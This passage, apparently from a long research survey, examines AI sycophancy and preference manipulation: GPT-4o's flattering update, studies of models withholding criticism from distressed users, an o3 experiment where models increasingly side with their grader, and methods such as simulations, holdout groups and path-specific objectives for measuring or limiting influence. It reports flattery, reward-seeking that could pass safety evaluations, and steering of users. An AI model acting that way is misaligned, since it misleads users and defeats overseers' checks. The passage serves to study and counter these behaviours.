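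The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, more recent data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse. It called this an early assessment and did not publish a test that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

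A small change in how rewards are weighted can make training favor agreeable replies over frank ones. Suppose an agreeable reply scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main reward but 0.5 higher on user ratings. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the frank reply scores 0.06 higher overall. If the main reward has 70%, the agreeable reply scores 0.01 higher.

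The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour before release, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

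The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If a model has learned to earn approval by agreeing with people, a test that measures approval will make it look better. The testers' vague unease was more useful because it didn't depend on what users had rewarded. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results are good.

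The case is strong evidence that a leading company can release a flattering model by giving too much weight to what users like. It doesn't demonstrate steering, because OpenAI published no measurements of how users changed, and the update lasted only a few days. OpenAI did admit in its first statement that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time" (quoted in Willison, 2025). There is also no sign that the model singled out gameable users. It flattered people so widely that the company noticed within days. A model that flattered only 2% of them might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

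### Preference data and personal profiles

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human judgements about chatbot replies to see whether human ratings generally favour agreement. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the reply should have corrected or questioned the user, since there's nothing wrong with agreeing when the user is right.

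The crowdworkers whose judgements make up HH-RLHF preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which used annotators from five countries. Much of this preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

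Their figures are less reassuring for a company that trains on its own users' ratings. When users made unjustified claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to such ratings, because its voters are ordinary users choosing the reply they like.

Personal information can increase agreement without any further training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Adding an earlier user conversation also raised it, even when that conversation was with a different person, while adding a long analytical text lowered it slightly. These results fit OpenAI's observation that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse. Memory notes like those the simulated therapist used to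 recognise gameable users can evidently make an ordinary chatbot more agreeable too.

### Sad users and withheld criticism

The user's mood also matters. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Each model first evaluated the post as a story about someone else, then answered it as a message from the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 27.7% of its critical judgements when it addressed the user directly, and Llama 3.3 withheld 46.3%. Changes in the other direction were rare.

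Part of this gap may exist because only the first prompt included a request for comments on the person's behaviour. A second comparison avoided that problem by changing only what the model was told about the user's mood. Mentioning an emotional state made most of the models more sycophantic, by 17 to 25 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Loneliness and distress had the largest effects. The models often avoided giving an opinion instead of openly taking the user's side, so a test for explicit agreement alone would miss much of the change.

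These two studies measure flattery in the replies, not its effect on the people who read them. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Cheng and colleagues which found that sycophantic models weakened users' intentions to act for the good of others and made them more dependent on the system. That would be steering, and it suggests that flattery can steer users without any plan to change them. The dependence could also strengthen the loop, since people who depend on a chatbot are likely to use it more and supply more of its ratings.

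### Models that side with their grader

A chatbot trained on ratings could learn that certain replies are rated highly, or it could learn to work out what its grader wants and provide that. The two are hard to tell apart unless the grader and the developer want different things. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts for versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training.

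They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents stated the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
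|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, models also sided more with the grader as training went on, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. The trend was stronger on some tests than on others, and the models were intermediate versions that had not had the safety training that would normally follow.

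No users took part, so the experiment doesn't show flattery or steering. But it raises a problem for the remedies above. A company worried about its users' ratings might add a judge model to penalise flattery, but the judge would be another grader. A model that has learned to follow graders could avoid flattery where it expects a penalty and keep flattering users elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues warn that it could also do well on safety evaluations, because those have graders too.

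## When shaping a person is manipulation

A developer who asks a judge model to penalise manipulation has to define manipulation for it. Influence alone can't be the definition, because people who buy a horror game want it to scare and mislead them. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues discuss a cautious proposal to treat all intentional influence as manipulative. They object that this would classify as manipulative a program that learns which order of mathematics exercises teaches best. Such a program has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive.

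Philosophers don't agree on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three families: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure. Many of these accounts assume a human manipulator. On the trickery view, as *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes it, a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are norms of belief, desire or emotion. A bandit algorithm has no beliefs about norms, so on this view it can't manipulate anyone.

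### Four axes

Carroll and colleagues compare definitions along four axes that also make sense for software:

- **Incentive:** the behaviour would raise the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** the system acts as if it were planning how the behaviour will affect its objective, and didn't just hit on it by chance.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
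- **Harm:** the person ends up worse off than if the system had not acted that way.

Every criterion for defining manipulation has problems. A definition based on incentives would include the many systems that never act on theirs, and would miss a program with random settings that manipulates someone by accident. Nobody agrees on how to measure intent, but a definition that leaves it out would count a harmful action that a program took only once while exploring its options.

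In discussing covertness, Carroll and colleagues argue that when a person knows about the influence, it is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. This leaves open what the person has to know, which could be that software is running at all, how it makes its choices, or how its developers trained it.

If manipulation is defined by harm, someone has to decide which changes to a person are bad. For example, registering people as organ donors unless they opt out works largely through inertia. Many people approve of the result, but others object that it bypasses people's own judgement. Carroll and colleagues also mention an earlier definition so broad that a story might count as manipulative for playing on the reader's emotions.

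### A director, a tutor and a companion

Suppose a game director secretly makes a fight easier because the player seems about to quit. If it works like EA's difficulty optimiser, it has an incentive to do this, because it earns reward for further rounds. It also has intent in the sense above, because it calculates how a win now will affect how many more rounds the player will play. The change is also covert by design. But the harm is usually slight, since the player gets past a level and then stops for the night.

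Consent could settle this case. A player can agree to a general policy without hearing about each instance, as people do when they ask a friend to surprise them. If players know that a game adapts and want it to, it is hard to call an easier fight manipulation. EA's players had no such choice. Consent to one purpose also doesn't cover every other purpose, so a player who wants an exciting evening hasn't agreed to harder fights meant to sell more extra lives.

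A studio might answer that every fight must have some difficulty, so choosing one can't be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a similar defence of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that make people more likely to pick one option. It gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the closing doors. The fact that some bumping was inevitable on that train doesn't excuse what he did.

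A tutor that makes a student less willing to try hard work may do far more harm with less sign of intent. Suppose its developers train it on star ratings and it plans only one lesson ahead. It sets easy work because easy work rates well today, and the change in the student's taste is a side effect. Carroll and colleagues discuss a possible test for intent, which is whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for user tampering is similar. If easy lessons stopped changing students' tastes, this tutor would still set them. A tutor that plans over a whole course might stop, because it accepted low ratings at the start only to get higher ones once tastes had changed.

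The student can see that the exercises are easy but may not notice a growing preference for easy ones. The developers may not notice it either, so the influence is covert even though nobody is hiding it. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers are responsible for making a system safe whether or not it has intent.

A companion that pleads with a user who is saying goodbye does so openly. The encyclopedia lists sulking and threatening to withdraw friendship among ten everyday tactics that people call manipulation, and notes that guilt trips and nagging are hard to miss. These examples are a problem for any account that says manipulation must be hidden. "Coercion" also poorly describes the companion's pleading, because the user can close the app.

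One solution is to count pressure as manipulation in its own right. Another is to require only that the purpose be hidden. For example, the user knows the companion is asking them to stay, but may not know that its makers select replies that make conversations longer. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, drop the requirement of secrecy and hold that manipulation can work on people who know exactly how it works.

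The pleading companion best fits the everyday meaning of "manipulation", but the tutor may do the most lasting damage. A developer who looked only for manipulation in that sense could easily miss the tutor's damage.

### Whose preferences should judge the change?

A student who has come to prefer easy lessons may sincerely deny that the tutor did any harm, though the same student would have been dismayed by this change when they enrolled. In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues model actions that can change the person who rates them, and ask whether a system should serve that person's earlier or later judgement.

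One of their examples adapts a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him to start, but once he is living as a poet, he will hate it.

The table shows what a system would do to Derek under each of eight objectives. It also covers the earlier examples of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, and Diana, whom it can nudge into exercising.

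| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Derek | Bob and Diana, over more than two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Leave him alone | Change them |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Push him until the last step, then stop | Change them |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Push him | Leave them alone |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person they would have been at each step without the system | Push him | Leave them alone |
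| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leave him alone | Leave them alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Push him | Leave them alone |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Leave him alone | Leave them alone |

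Bob and Diana are in the same column because their cases are mathematically identical. Any objective that protects Bob also leaves Diana on the couch, unless the designers decide which self is better for each of them. Privileged reward lets them do this, but the mathematics then only implements their moral decision.

Final reward is even more open to unwanted influence than real-time reward, because it ignores the earlier selves' evaluations and can be increased by converting Bob even in a single step. Under final reward, the best policy keeps Derek writing until the last step and then lets him stop, apparently so that he recovers his ambition in time to approve of it all. Carroll and colleagues liken this to ordinary chatbot training, in which people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

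Optimizing for a person's initial reward resembles Carey and colleagues' fix for social media feeds, which relied on the user's original opinions. Both can keep people as they were. In another example, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It may then go on encouraging them, even if he would later have come to question them. Serving an old wish can also make someone miserable. Derek rates each step of a poet's life at −10, but the system keeps pushing him towards it because he once wanted it.

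Natural-shifts reward judges an AI's actions by the person's preferences as they would have changed without the AI. Derek would have kept dreaming of poetry, so this objective also rewards the AI for pushing him. It gives a tutor no credit for a taste that the student would never have developed without the tutor.

Carroll and colleagues work through a similar problem in the cooking game *Overcooked*, where a robot helps a human player. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, and players come to enjoy whichever job they do. Suppose a player at first likes only delivering plates. Under real-time or final reward, the robot would gain by blocking the plates until the player switched to onions and learned to enjoy delivering them, because each soup needs three times as many onions as plates. Under initial reward, the robot would gain by keeping the player away from onions, in case the player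 came to enjoy delivering them.

The two most cautious objectives avoid these problems but may leave the system with nothing to do. Constrained real-time reward forbids any change in how the person develops, which rules out most teaching. ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", allows a policy π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as the person would judge it in cognitive state θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that no other passing policy beats for one self without being worse for another. This allows changes that every self welcomes. But when the selves disagree as sharply as Bob's do, only inaction passes.

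The rule can also be too lenient, depending on what counts as inaction. The invented student who learned to prefer easy tasks would rate easy or hard lessons above no lessons, before and after the change. A tutor that steers the student towards easy work therefore passes if inaction means no lessons, but fails if it means an ordinary course of hard tasks, because the easy course is worse by the student's original standards.

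None of the eight objectives works in every case, but Carroll and colleagues remain fairly hopeful, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which of a person's selves should count.

### Asking people how they want to change

Designers could ask users which changes to their preferences they would welcome. The answers would be meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences. Someone may dislike mushrooms but wish they liked them, or enjoy a film but wish they didn't, which Ashton and Franklin call a guilty pleasure. They argue that only meta-preferences can distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. A system that avoided every "unnatural" change would fail users who want it to broaden their tastes.

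People also care about how they are changed. A student may want to learn to like hard problems by practicing, but not by having a chatbot make them ashamed of doing easy ones.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn people how an item might change them, as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show users the tastes it has inferred and let them say which ones they recognise. In the 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues propose asking Facebook users how much time they want to spend on the site next month. After a change, the company could ask users whether they approve of it.

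A person's approval afterwards isn't enough to show that shaping them was legitimate. The 2024 paper describes a test by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, under which a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that a bad nudge may work by changing that judgement, and suggests that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. A tutor that makes a student content with easy work could pass Paul and Sunstein's test but would probably fail Pettigrew's.

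Meta-preferences are steadier than ordinary preferences, since walking past a fast-food restaurant may change what you want for lunch but not your wish to be healthy. But Ashton and Franklin admit that a system could change meta-preferences too, and then change the person with permission. A companion might do this by treating a user's every wish for an evening alone as a sign of coldness. Answers that people gave before they first used the product are free of its influence, but if the company relied on them for years, it would again be keeping people as they were.

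Franklin and colleagues say that a weak wish to be different, even a sincere one, should not automatically override a strong present desire. Many philosophers would ask what the person would want if they were calm, well informed and had time to think. Franklin and colleagues point out that some people feel their true preferences come out in emotional moments, so choosing the calm self already takes a side against them.

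### Changes nobody can judge in advance

Approval beforehand means little if people can't know what they are approving. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul argues that some experiences teach us things we couldn't have learned any other way and change what we care about. For example, someone deciding whether to have a first child can't know what parenthood will be like for the person they would become. In *Transformative Education* (2021), Paul and Quiggin extend the idea to universities and describe a successful degree as a conceptual revolution in the student. If they are right, a rule requiring fully informed approval in advance would forbid some of the best teaching.

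The philosopher Agnes Callard offers a way to tell such teaching from a change that someone merely undergoes. *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard, 2017) separates self-cultivation, in which people gain skills or habits that serve values they already have, from aspiration, in which they work to acquire new values. *Aspiration*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of Callard's book on the subject, mentions a person who has to work at staying awake in a music appreciation class and can't yet hear what is good about the music. Callard calls this person's reason for going "proleptic". *Proleptic Reasons* explains that such a learner knows that their appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it.

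Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, discusses a puzzle about how people can change their own values. If the new values continue the old ones, the person hasn't really changed, but if they break with the old ones, it is hard to see how the change could be the person's own work. Callard describes a gradual process rather than a single decision followed by a transformation. Someone learning to appreciate music, for example, attends another concert, understands a little more, and has a slightly better reason to attend the next.

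A ratings log might treat two students alike even though only one of them aspired to change. The first student struggles with hard problems because they suspect there is something in mathematics they can't yet see, and they end up loving it. The second develops a taste for easy work without ever having tried to acquire one.

The distinction has limits as a rule for designers. Some children practise the piano for years because a parent makes them, and are glad of it later, although they weren't aspiring to anything at first. Software can also make people feel that they are working on themselves when they are only collecting badges.

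### When a score replaces a value

People can hand over their values knowingly. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple on holiday in Europe who refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps for their Fitbits. Value capture starts with a person whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings offer a simplified version of those values, often a number, and that version comes to dominate their decisions without their adapting it to their own life.

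It counts as capture even if the person agreed to it, as people often do because the numbers motivate them. The problem is that a measure designed to work for thousands of people can't fit any one of them closely. Nguyen doesn't object to scores as such. Someone who checks after a few months whether counting steps has made them feel better, and stops if it hasn't, is using the number for their own purposes.

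A study of American law school rankings by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder is part of the evidence that this happens. Before a magazine began publishing the rankings, applicants often had to ask themselves what they wanted from a legal education, because the schools had different missions. Afterwards, most of the applicants whose online discussions the sociologists studied seemed to care directly about getting into the highest-ranked school, and some had never worked out what else they wanted. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes an interview in which Nguyen again includes people whose values are still developing, as most school pupils' are.

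Players usually have some protection because a game ends. In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), Nguyen argues that people often take on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle, and drop it when the game is over. A daily streak in a learning app has no such ending, so someone who took up French to talk to their grandmother may find themselves doing the shortest available lesson at ten to midnight to keep the streak. Nothing was hidden from the learner, and the effect may not have been planned, so checking for covert influence would reveal nothing wrong.

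Groups are vulnerable too. One of Nguyen's examples is a philosophy department that comes under the influence of its university's student evaluation scores. In what Nguyen calls application capture, people still describe their values as before but use the metric to make decisions. A team that builds a tutor may sincerely say it cares about learning and still choose every release by user retention. The people who should notice what the reward leaves out would then be relying on the same number the software is trained to raise.

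### Is engagement evidence of value?

There is a strong case for judging software by how much people use it, because someone who gives an evening to a game gives up everything else they could have done with that time. Economists call a preference that shows in choices a revealed preference. Franklin and colleagues report that designers of recommender systems have widely abandoned ratings because ratings predicted behaviour less well. Saying that players don't really value a game they play every night means claiming to know what they value better than they do.

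Defenders of engagement can also accept that tastes change and argue that perhaps only a person's current opinion should count, because the current person is the one having the experience. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker went further in 1977, arguing that explanations based on changing tastes usually disguise a failure of analysis. Tricks should also wear off, because people who regret their time will leave. A company that tracks return visits over several months should therefore end up with software that people are glad to use.

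But behaviour alone doesn't reveal preferences. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2018 formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, which shows that no observer can infer both a person's preferences and their level of rationality from behaviour without assumptions about what the person ought to want. Someone who plays until three in the morning may love the game or may be bad at stopping, and the log would be the same either way. Carroll and colleagues note that a system that ignored human error could conclude that a weak chess player was trying to lose. Choices also depend on the alternatives, as they did for the chatbot user who wished for a person to talk to and had nobody.

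The appeal to the present self is weakest when the software helped shape that self. If it made a student prefer easy work, the student's enjoyment of easy work can't show that the change was good. Tracking return visits can help detect some tricks, since clickbait eventually drives readers away, but return visits also rise when people become dependent. In the farewell experiments, the hook kept people talking even though they didn't expect to enjoy it more.

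Engagement is reasonable evidence of value when people know what they are getting, can easily stop and have something else to do. That evidence gets weaker as a company selects for engagement. If people spend hours with the first version of a companion app, they probably like it. But if the company chooses each new version because people used it longer than the last, some of the hours spent with the tenth version may come from people who would rather have stopped.

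## Measuring and limiting a system's influence on its users

Usage figures don't show whether a product has served people's tastes or changed them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes checking for such changes before release by testing a new policy on simulated users. Developers train the simulation on old logs to model how people's preferences tend to change. They then compare the changes under the new policy with a safe shift, a change they have decided to trust.

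### Simulating users before release

Logs record what a recommender offered and what each user chose, but not what the user wanted. Carroll and colleagues therefore represent a person's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, *u*_t, and each item as another list, *x*. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives *u*_t · *x*, the engagement that the person gets from the item. They also assume a choice rule, under which people are more likely to pick an item if it engages them more or makes up more of what is on offer. The method then has four steps:

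1. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates their present preferences. The choice rule turns this estimate into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network to make the predictions fit the log.
2. The new policy selects the next set of items for that user, and the choice rule picks one on the user's behalf.
3. The program adds this simulated choice to the history, estimates the preferences again and repeats the process for as many steps as the developers want to look ahead.
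4. The developers run this for many users and compare the resulting preferences with those under a safe shift.

An earlier version of the product may already have changed the people in the log, so Carroll and colleagues train another network to infer from a user's later choices the preferences that user probably started with. The simulation can then begin with those preferences.

They measure the distance between the new policy's effect and a safe shift as

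*D* = Σ_t E[*x*_t · *u*_t^π − *x*_t · *u*_t^safe],

where *x*_t is the item the user picks at time *t* under the new policy π, *u*_t^π is the user's preferences under that policy, and *u*_t^safe is their preferences under the safe shift. Each term is the extra engagement that the person gets from the item because the policy has changed them.

The invented student who came to prefer easy tasks rated twenty easy sessions at 17.4 in total, but they were worth only 6.0 by the student's original preferences. If the safe shift is no change in preferences, *D* is 11.4. A course of hard tasks doesn't change this student's preferences, so its *D* is 0.

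But people's tastes also change for reasons unrelated to software, and using a baseline of no change would make all of those changes look suspicious. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second baseline, the preferences users would develop with a recommender that chooses at random. They call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts" and use them to approximate how preferences would change without a recommender.

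A random baseline can hide much of a system's influence. A random tutor sets easy tasks half the time, and the invented student changes after a single easy session, so a random tutor would almost certainly change the student within a few sessions too. Against this baseline, *D* for the easy course falls from 11.4 to about 0.6. Real students change more slowly, but a team should still check how its baseline affects people before treating it as harmless.

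### What the simulation found

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. Users chose more predictably in some regions of the circle, so a recommender could earn more engagement by shifting their preferences there. They compared a recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement with a short-sighted one. They also trained a version of each with a penalty for shifting users' preferences. To apply the penalty, they added two scores to the reward, one based on how well the same items matched the user's initial preferences and the other on how well they matched the user's natural preferences.

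| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender moved users away from their initial preferences and concentrated them in one region. Its total was 35% lower than the short-sighted recommender's, and the short-sighted recommender's total was 40% lower than the penalised long-term recommender's.

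These percentages depend on how much the two added scores count. On engagement alone, the unpenalised long-term recommender easily does best. It falls behind the short-sighted one only if each added score counts at least about a third as much as engagement. The case for the penalty depends less on this weighting, because the penalised long-term recommender beats the short-sighted one even if each added score counts only 7% as much as engagement. However, it got 30% less engagement than the unpenalised version, a loss that a company may find hard to accept.

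These results used the true rules by which the simulated users changed, and no company has such rules for its real users. When Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised recommender on the learned simulation instead, it did almost as well, with a true total of 15.52. The learned simulation also ranked the policies in the right order, but it overrated the worst one, giving an unpenalised recommender a total of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company could use such a simulation to choose between two versions, but shouldn't rely on it to judge whether a version is safe enough.

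The method also needs a rule for how users choose, because without one a change in what they pick could mean either new tastes or a new way of choosing. In the tests, a somewhat inaccurate rule did little damage, and poor predictions of users' choices were a partial sign of the error. It is less certain that changes in real people can be detected from logs. Carroll and colleagues expect real preferences to depend on beliefs about the world as well as on what a recommender shows, and they designed their simulated users so that a recommender would score better by manipulating them. A good simulation could also help a company steer people, because the company could use it to train a recommender without the penalty.

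### Taking away the incentive

A penalty offsets the reward for steering users but leaves it in place. The alternative is to remove the reward. In Carey and colleagues' diagram of a social media feed, this reward arises on the path posts → user's opinions → clicks. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a test for this kind of incentive. The test supposes that the feed could choose its effect on opinions separately from all its other effects. If that choice would matter to its reward, the incentive exists.

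Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the incentive by scoring actions differently. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify how it should be and easy to harm deliberately, and a person's political beliefs might be an example. A path-specific objective scores an action *a* by

the expected total reward after *a*, with *Z* as it would have been after *ā*,

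where *Z* is the delicate part and *ā* is a default action. The system gets credit for everything the action achieves except what it achieves by changing *Z*.

In one example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, next to a river. A robot trained in the ordinary way pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. Under a path-specific objective, the robot gets no credit for a route it cleared by pushing someone, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short route.

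For the invented student, taste is the delicate part. A path-specific objective scores the twenty easy sessions at 6.0 and the hard ones at 12.0, so the tutor sets hard tasks. If a tiring new job later makes the student prefer easy work, the tutor can adapt, because each decision can start from the student's present taste. This partly answers the worry that a frozen model of people's old tastes would serve them badly.

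The tutor will also adapt to changes it caused by accident. A single accidental easy session would make this student prefer easy work, and the tutor would then set easy tasks permanently. Like a short-sighted tutor, it could also strengthen a slight preference for easy work just by catering to it. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it.

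They tested the method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built. It slowed the drift in readers' interests, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. (Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end.) But the drift continued, and even random articles caused some, because the simulated readers always became more interested in whatever they saw. Carroll and colleagues' penalty could catch this kind of drift because it compares outcomes, regardless of how they came about.

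The path-specific score is also hard to calculate. A tutoring company could run an experiment to measure how pupils rate lessons after a month of easy work. But the score depends on how pupils would rate lessons if they had done the month's work and kept the tastes of pupils who hadn't, and no such pupils exist. Except for effects one step ahead, experiments alone can't supply these ratings, so the company needs a simulation or further assumptions. Its designers must also decide what counts as taste, find a way to measure it and draw the right arrows in the causal diagram. Carey and colleagues add that removing an incentive to change one variable achieves little if another variable can stand in for it. A companion app that gains nothing from changing a user's opinion of it might still gain from changing the user's bedtime.

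### Holdout groups

A product team can check for influence without a model of the user's mind. The simplest way is to leave a randomly chosen group of users, called a holdout group, out of one or more changes and compare them with everyone else much later. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a holdout group at Facebook whose feed used fewer of the ranking rules that favour quality, such as those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the holdout group after three months.

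Such reversals seem to be uncommon. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, most of whom did not consider reversals a widespread concern. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The experts named some exceptions, including changes to content quality and "hyper monetization" in games, which raises revenue at first and then drives players away.

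This helps companies that want to predict their own usage figures, but it provides little evidence about steering. Two months may be too short for tastes to change, and all of these tests measured what users did for the company. A lasting rise in return visits could also indicate dependence. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's 2025 report *Better Feeds* recommends continuous holdout experiments of at least 12 months, with published results, an independent audit and measures of long-term value to users.

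Holdouts are harder to interpret when the system keeps learning. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a long test usually compares the holdout with a product that developers keep changing, so the result can't be traced to any one change. An algorithm that trains on data from both groups also changes without anyone editing it. If a tutoring company retrained the holdout's tutor on everyone's ratings, that tutor would change in some of the same ways as the main one, and the gap between the groups would shrink. The holdout needs a frozen version of the system, and preferably new users, since existing users may have changed already.

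### Outcomes that are hard to influence cheaply

A useful measure can fail once a team tries to raise it. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that finds that people who are active on day 7 are usually still active on day 60. The company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, and activity on day 7 no longer predicts activity on day 60. A better measure is one that the product can improve only by doing its job, such as students' scores on a later test taken without the software.

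*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes short tests of this kind with adults recruited online. Some participants could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of fraction problems, and the others had no AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

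| Last three problems | Had used AI | Had not used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Skipped, first experiment | 20% | 11% |
| Solved, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Skipped, second experiment | 10% | 7% |

The first experiment exaggerated the gap because it excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that check by asking for the answers. The second experiment tested participants before the AI was available, and its difference in skipping could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.24). People who said they had mainly asked for answers skipped significantly more often, at a rate of 13%, but nobody had assigned them to use the AI that way.

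Skipping is still useful to record because it may reveal a lost tolerance for effort that a score alone would not show. But these participants had used the AI for only about ten minutes, and some may just have been annoyed to lose it. A tutoring company could wait a week before giving the test, which would let the annoyance pass and also show what students remember.

For games and companions, the nearest equivalent is a survey after a break. Anderson and colleagues suggest measuring regret and progress towards the user's own goals. They explain that developers rarely train on these outcomes because the results arrive late, are noisy and are hard to trace to any one reply. The outcomes are therefore more practical for deciding whether to release a version than for training it. Some platforms ask about the last session when the next one begins, but this leaves out everyone who didn't come back,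 so a company that wants to know whether people regret their time also has to contact those who left.

### Finding harm to a few people

Surveys about people's lives need large samples. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes in ranking usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare a new ranking system with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports a field test of alternative ranking algorithms. The main change was 0.03 standard deviations, and well-being did not change significantly. A conventional test needs about 17,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations.

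Harm to a small group is even harder to detect. Suppose a companion app makes 2% of its users lonelier by half a standard deviation and has no effect on the rest. The average moves by 0.01 standard deviations, and a team would need about 157,000 people in each group to detect it. If the team knew in advance which users were at risk, it would need only about 63 of those users in each group.

The team should therefore choose its subgroups before the trial, using information from before people had the product. For a companion app, these might be people who already scored high on loneliness. If the team picked out the heaviest users afterwards, the app would have influenced who was in the group. Choosing a few subgroups in advance also reduces false alarms, since a team that makes twenty comparisons where the product has no effect should expect about one to look significant at the usual 5% threshold.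 YouTube has applied a similar idea to training, adjusting its recommender to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5% of users most exposed to it.

### Limiting what the system can learn

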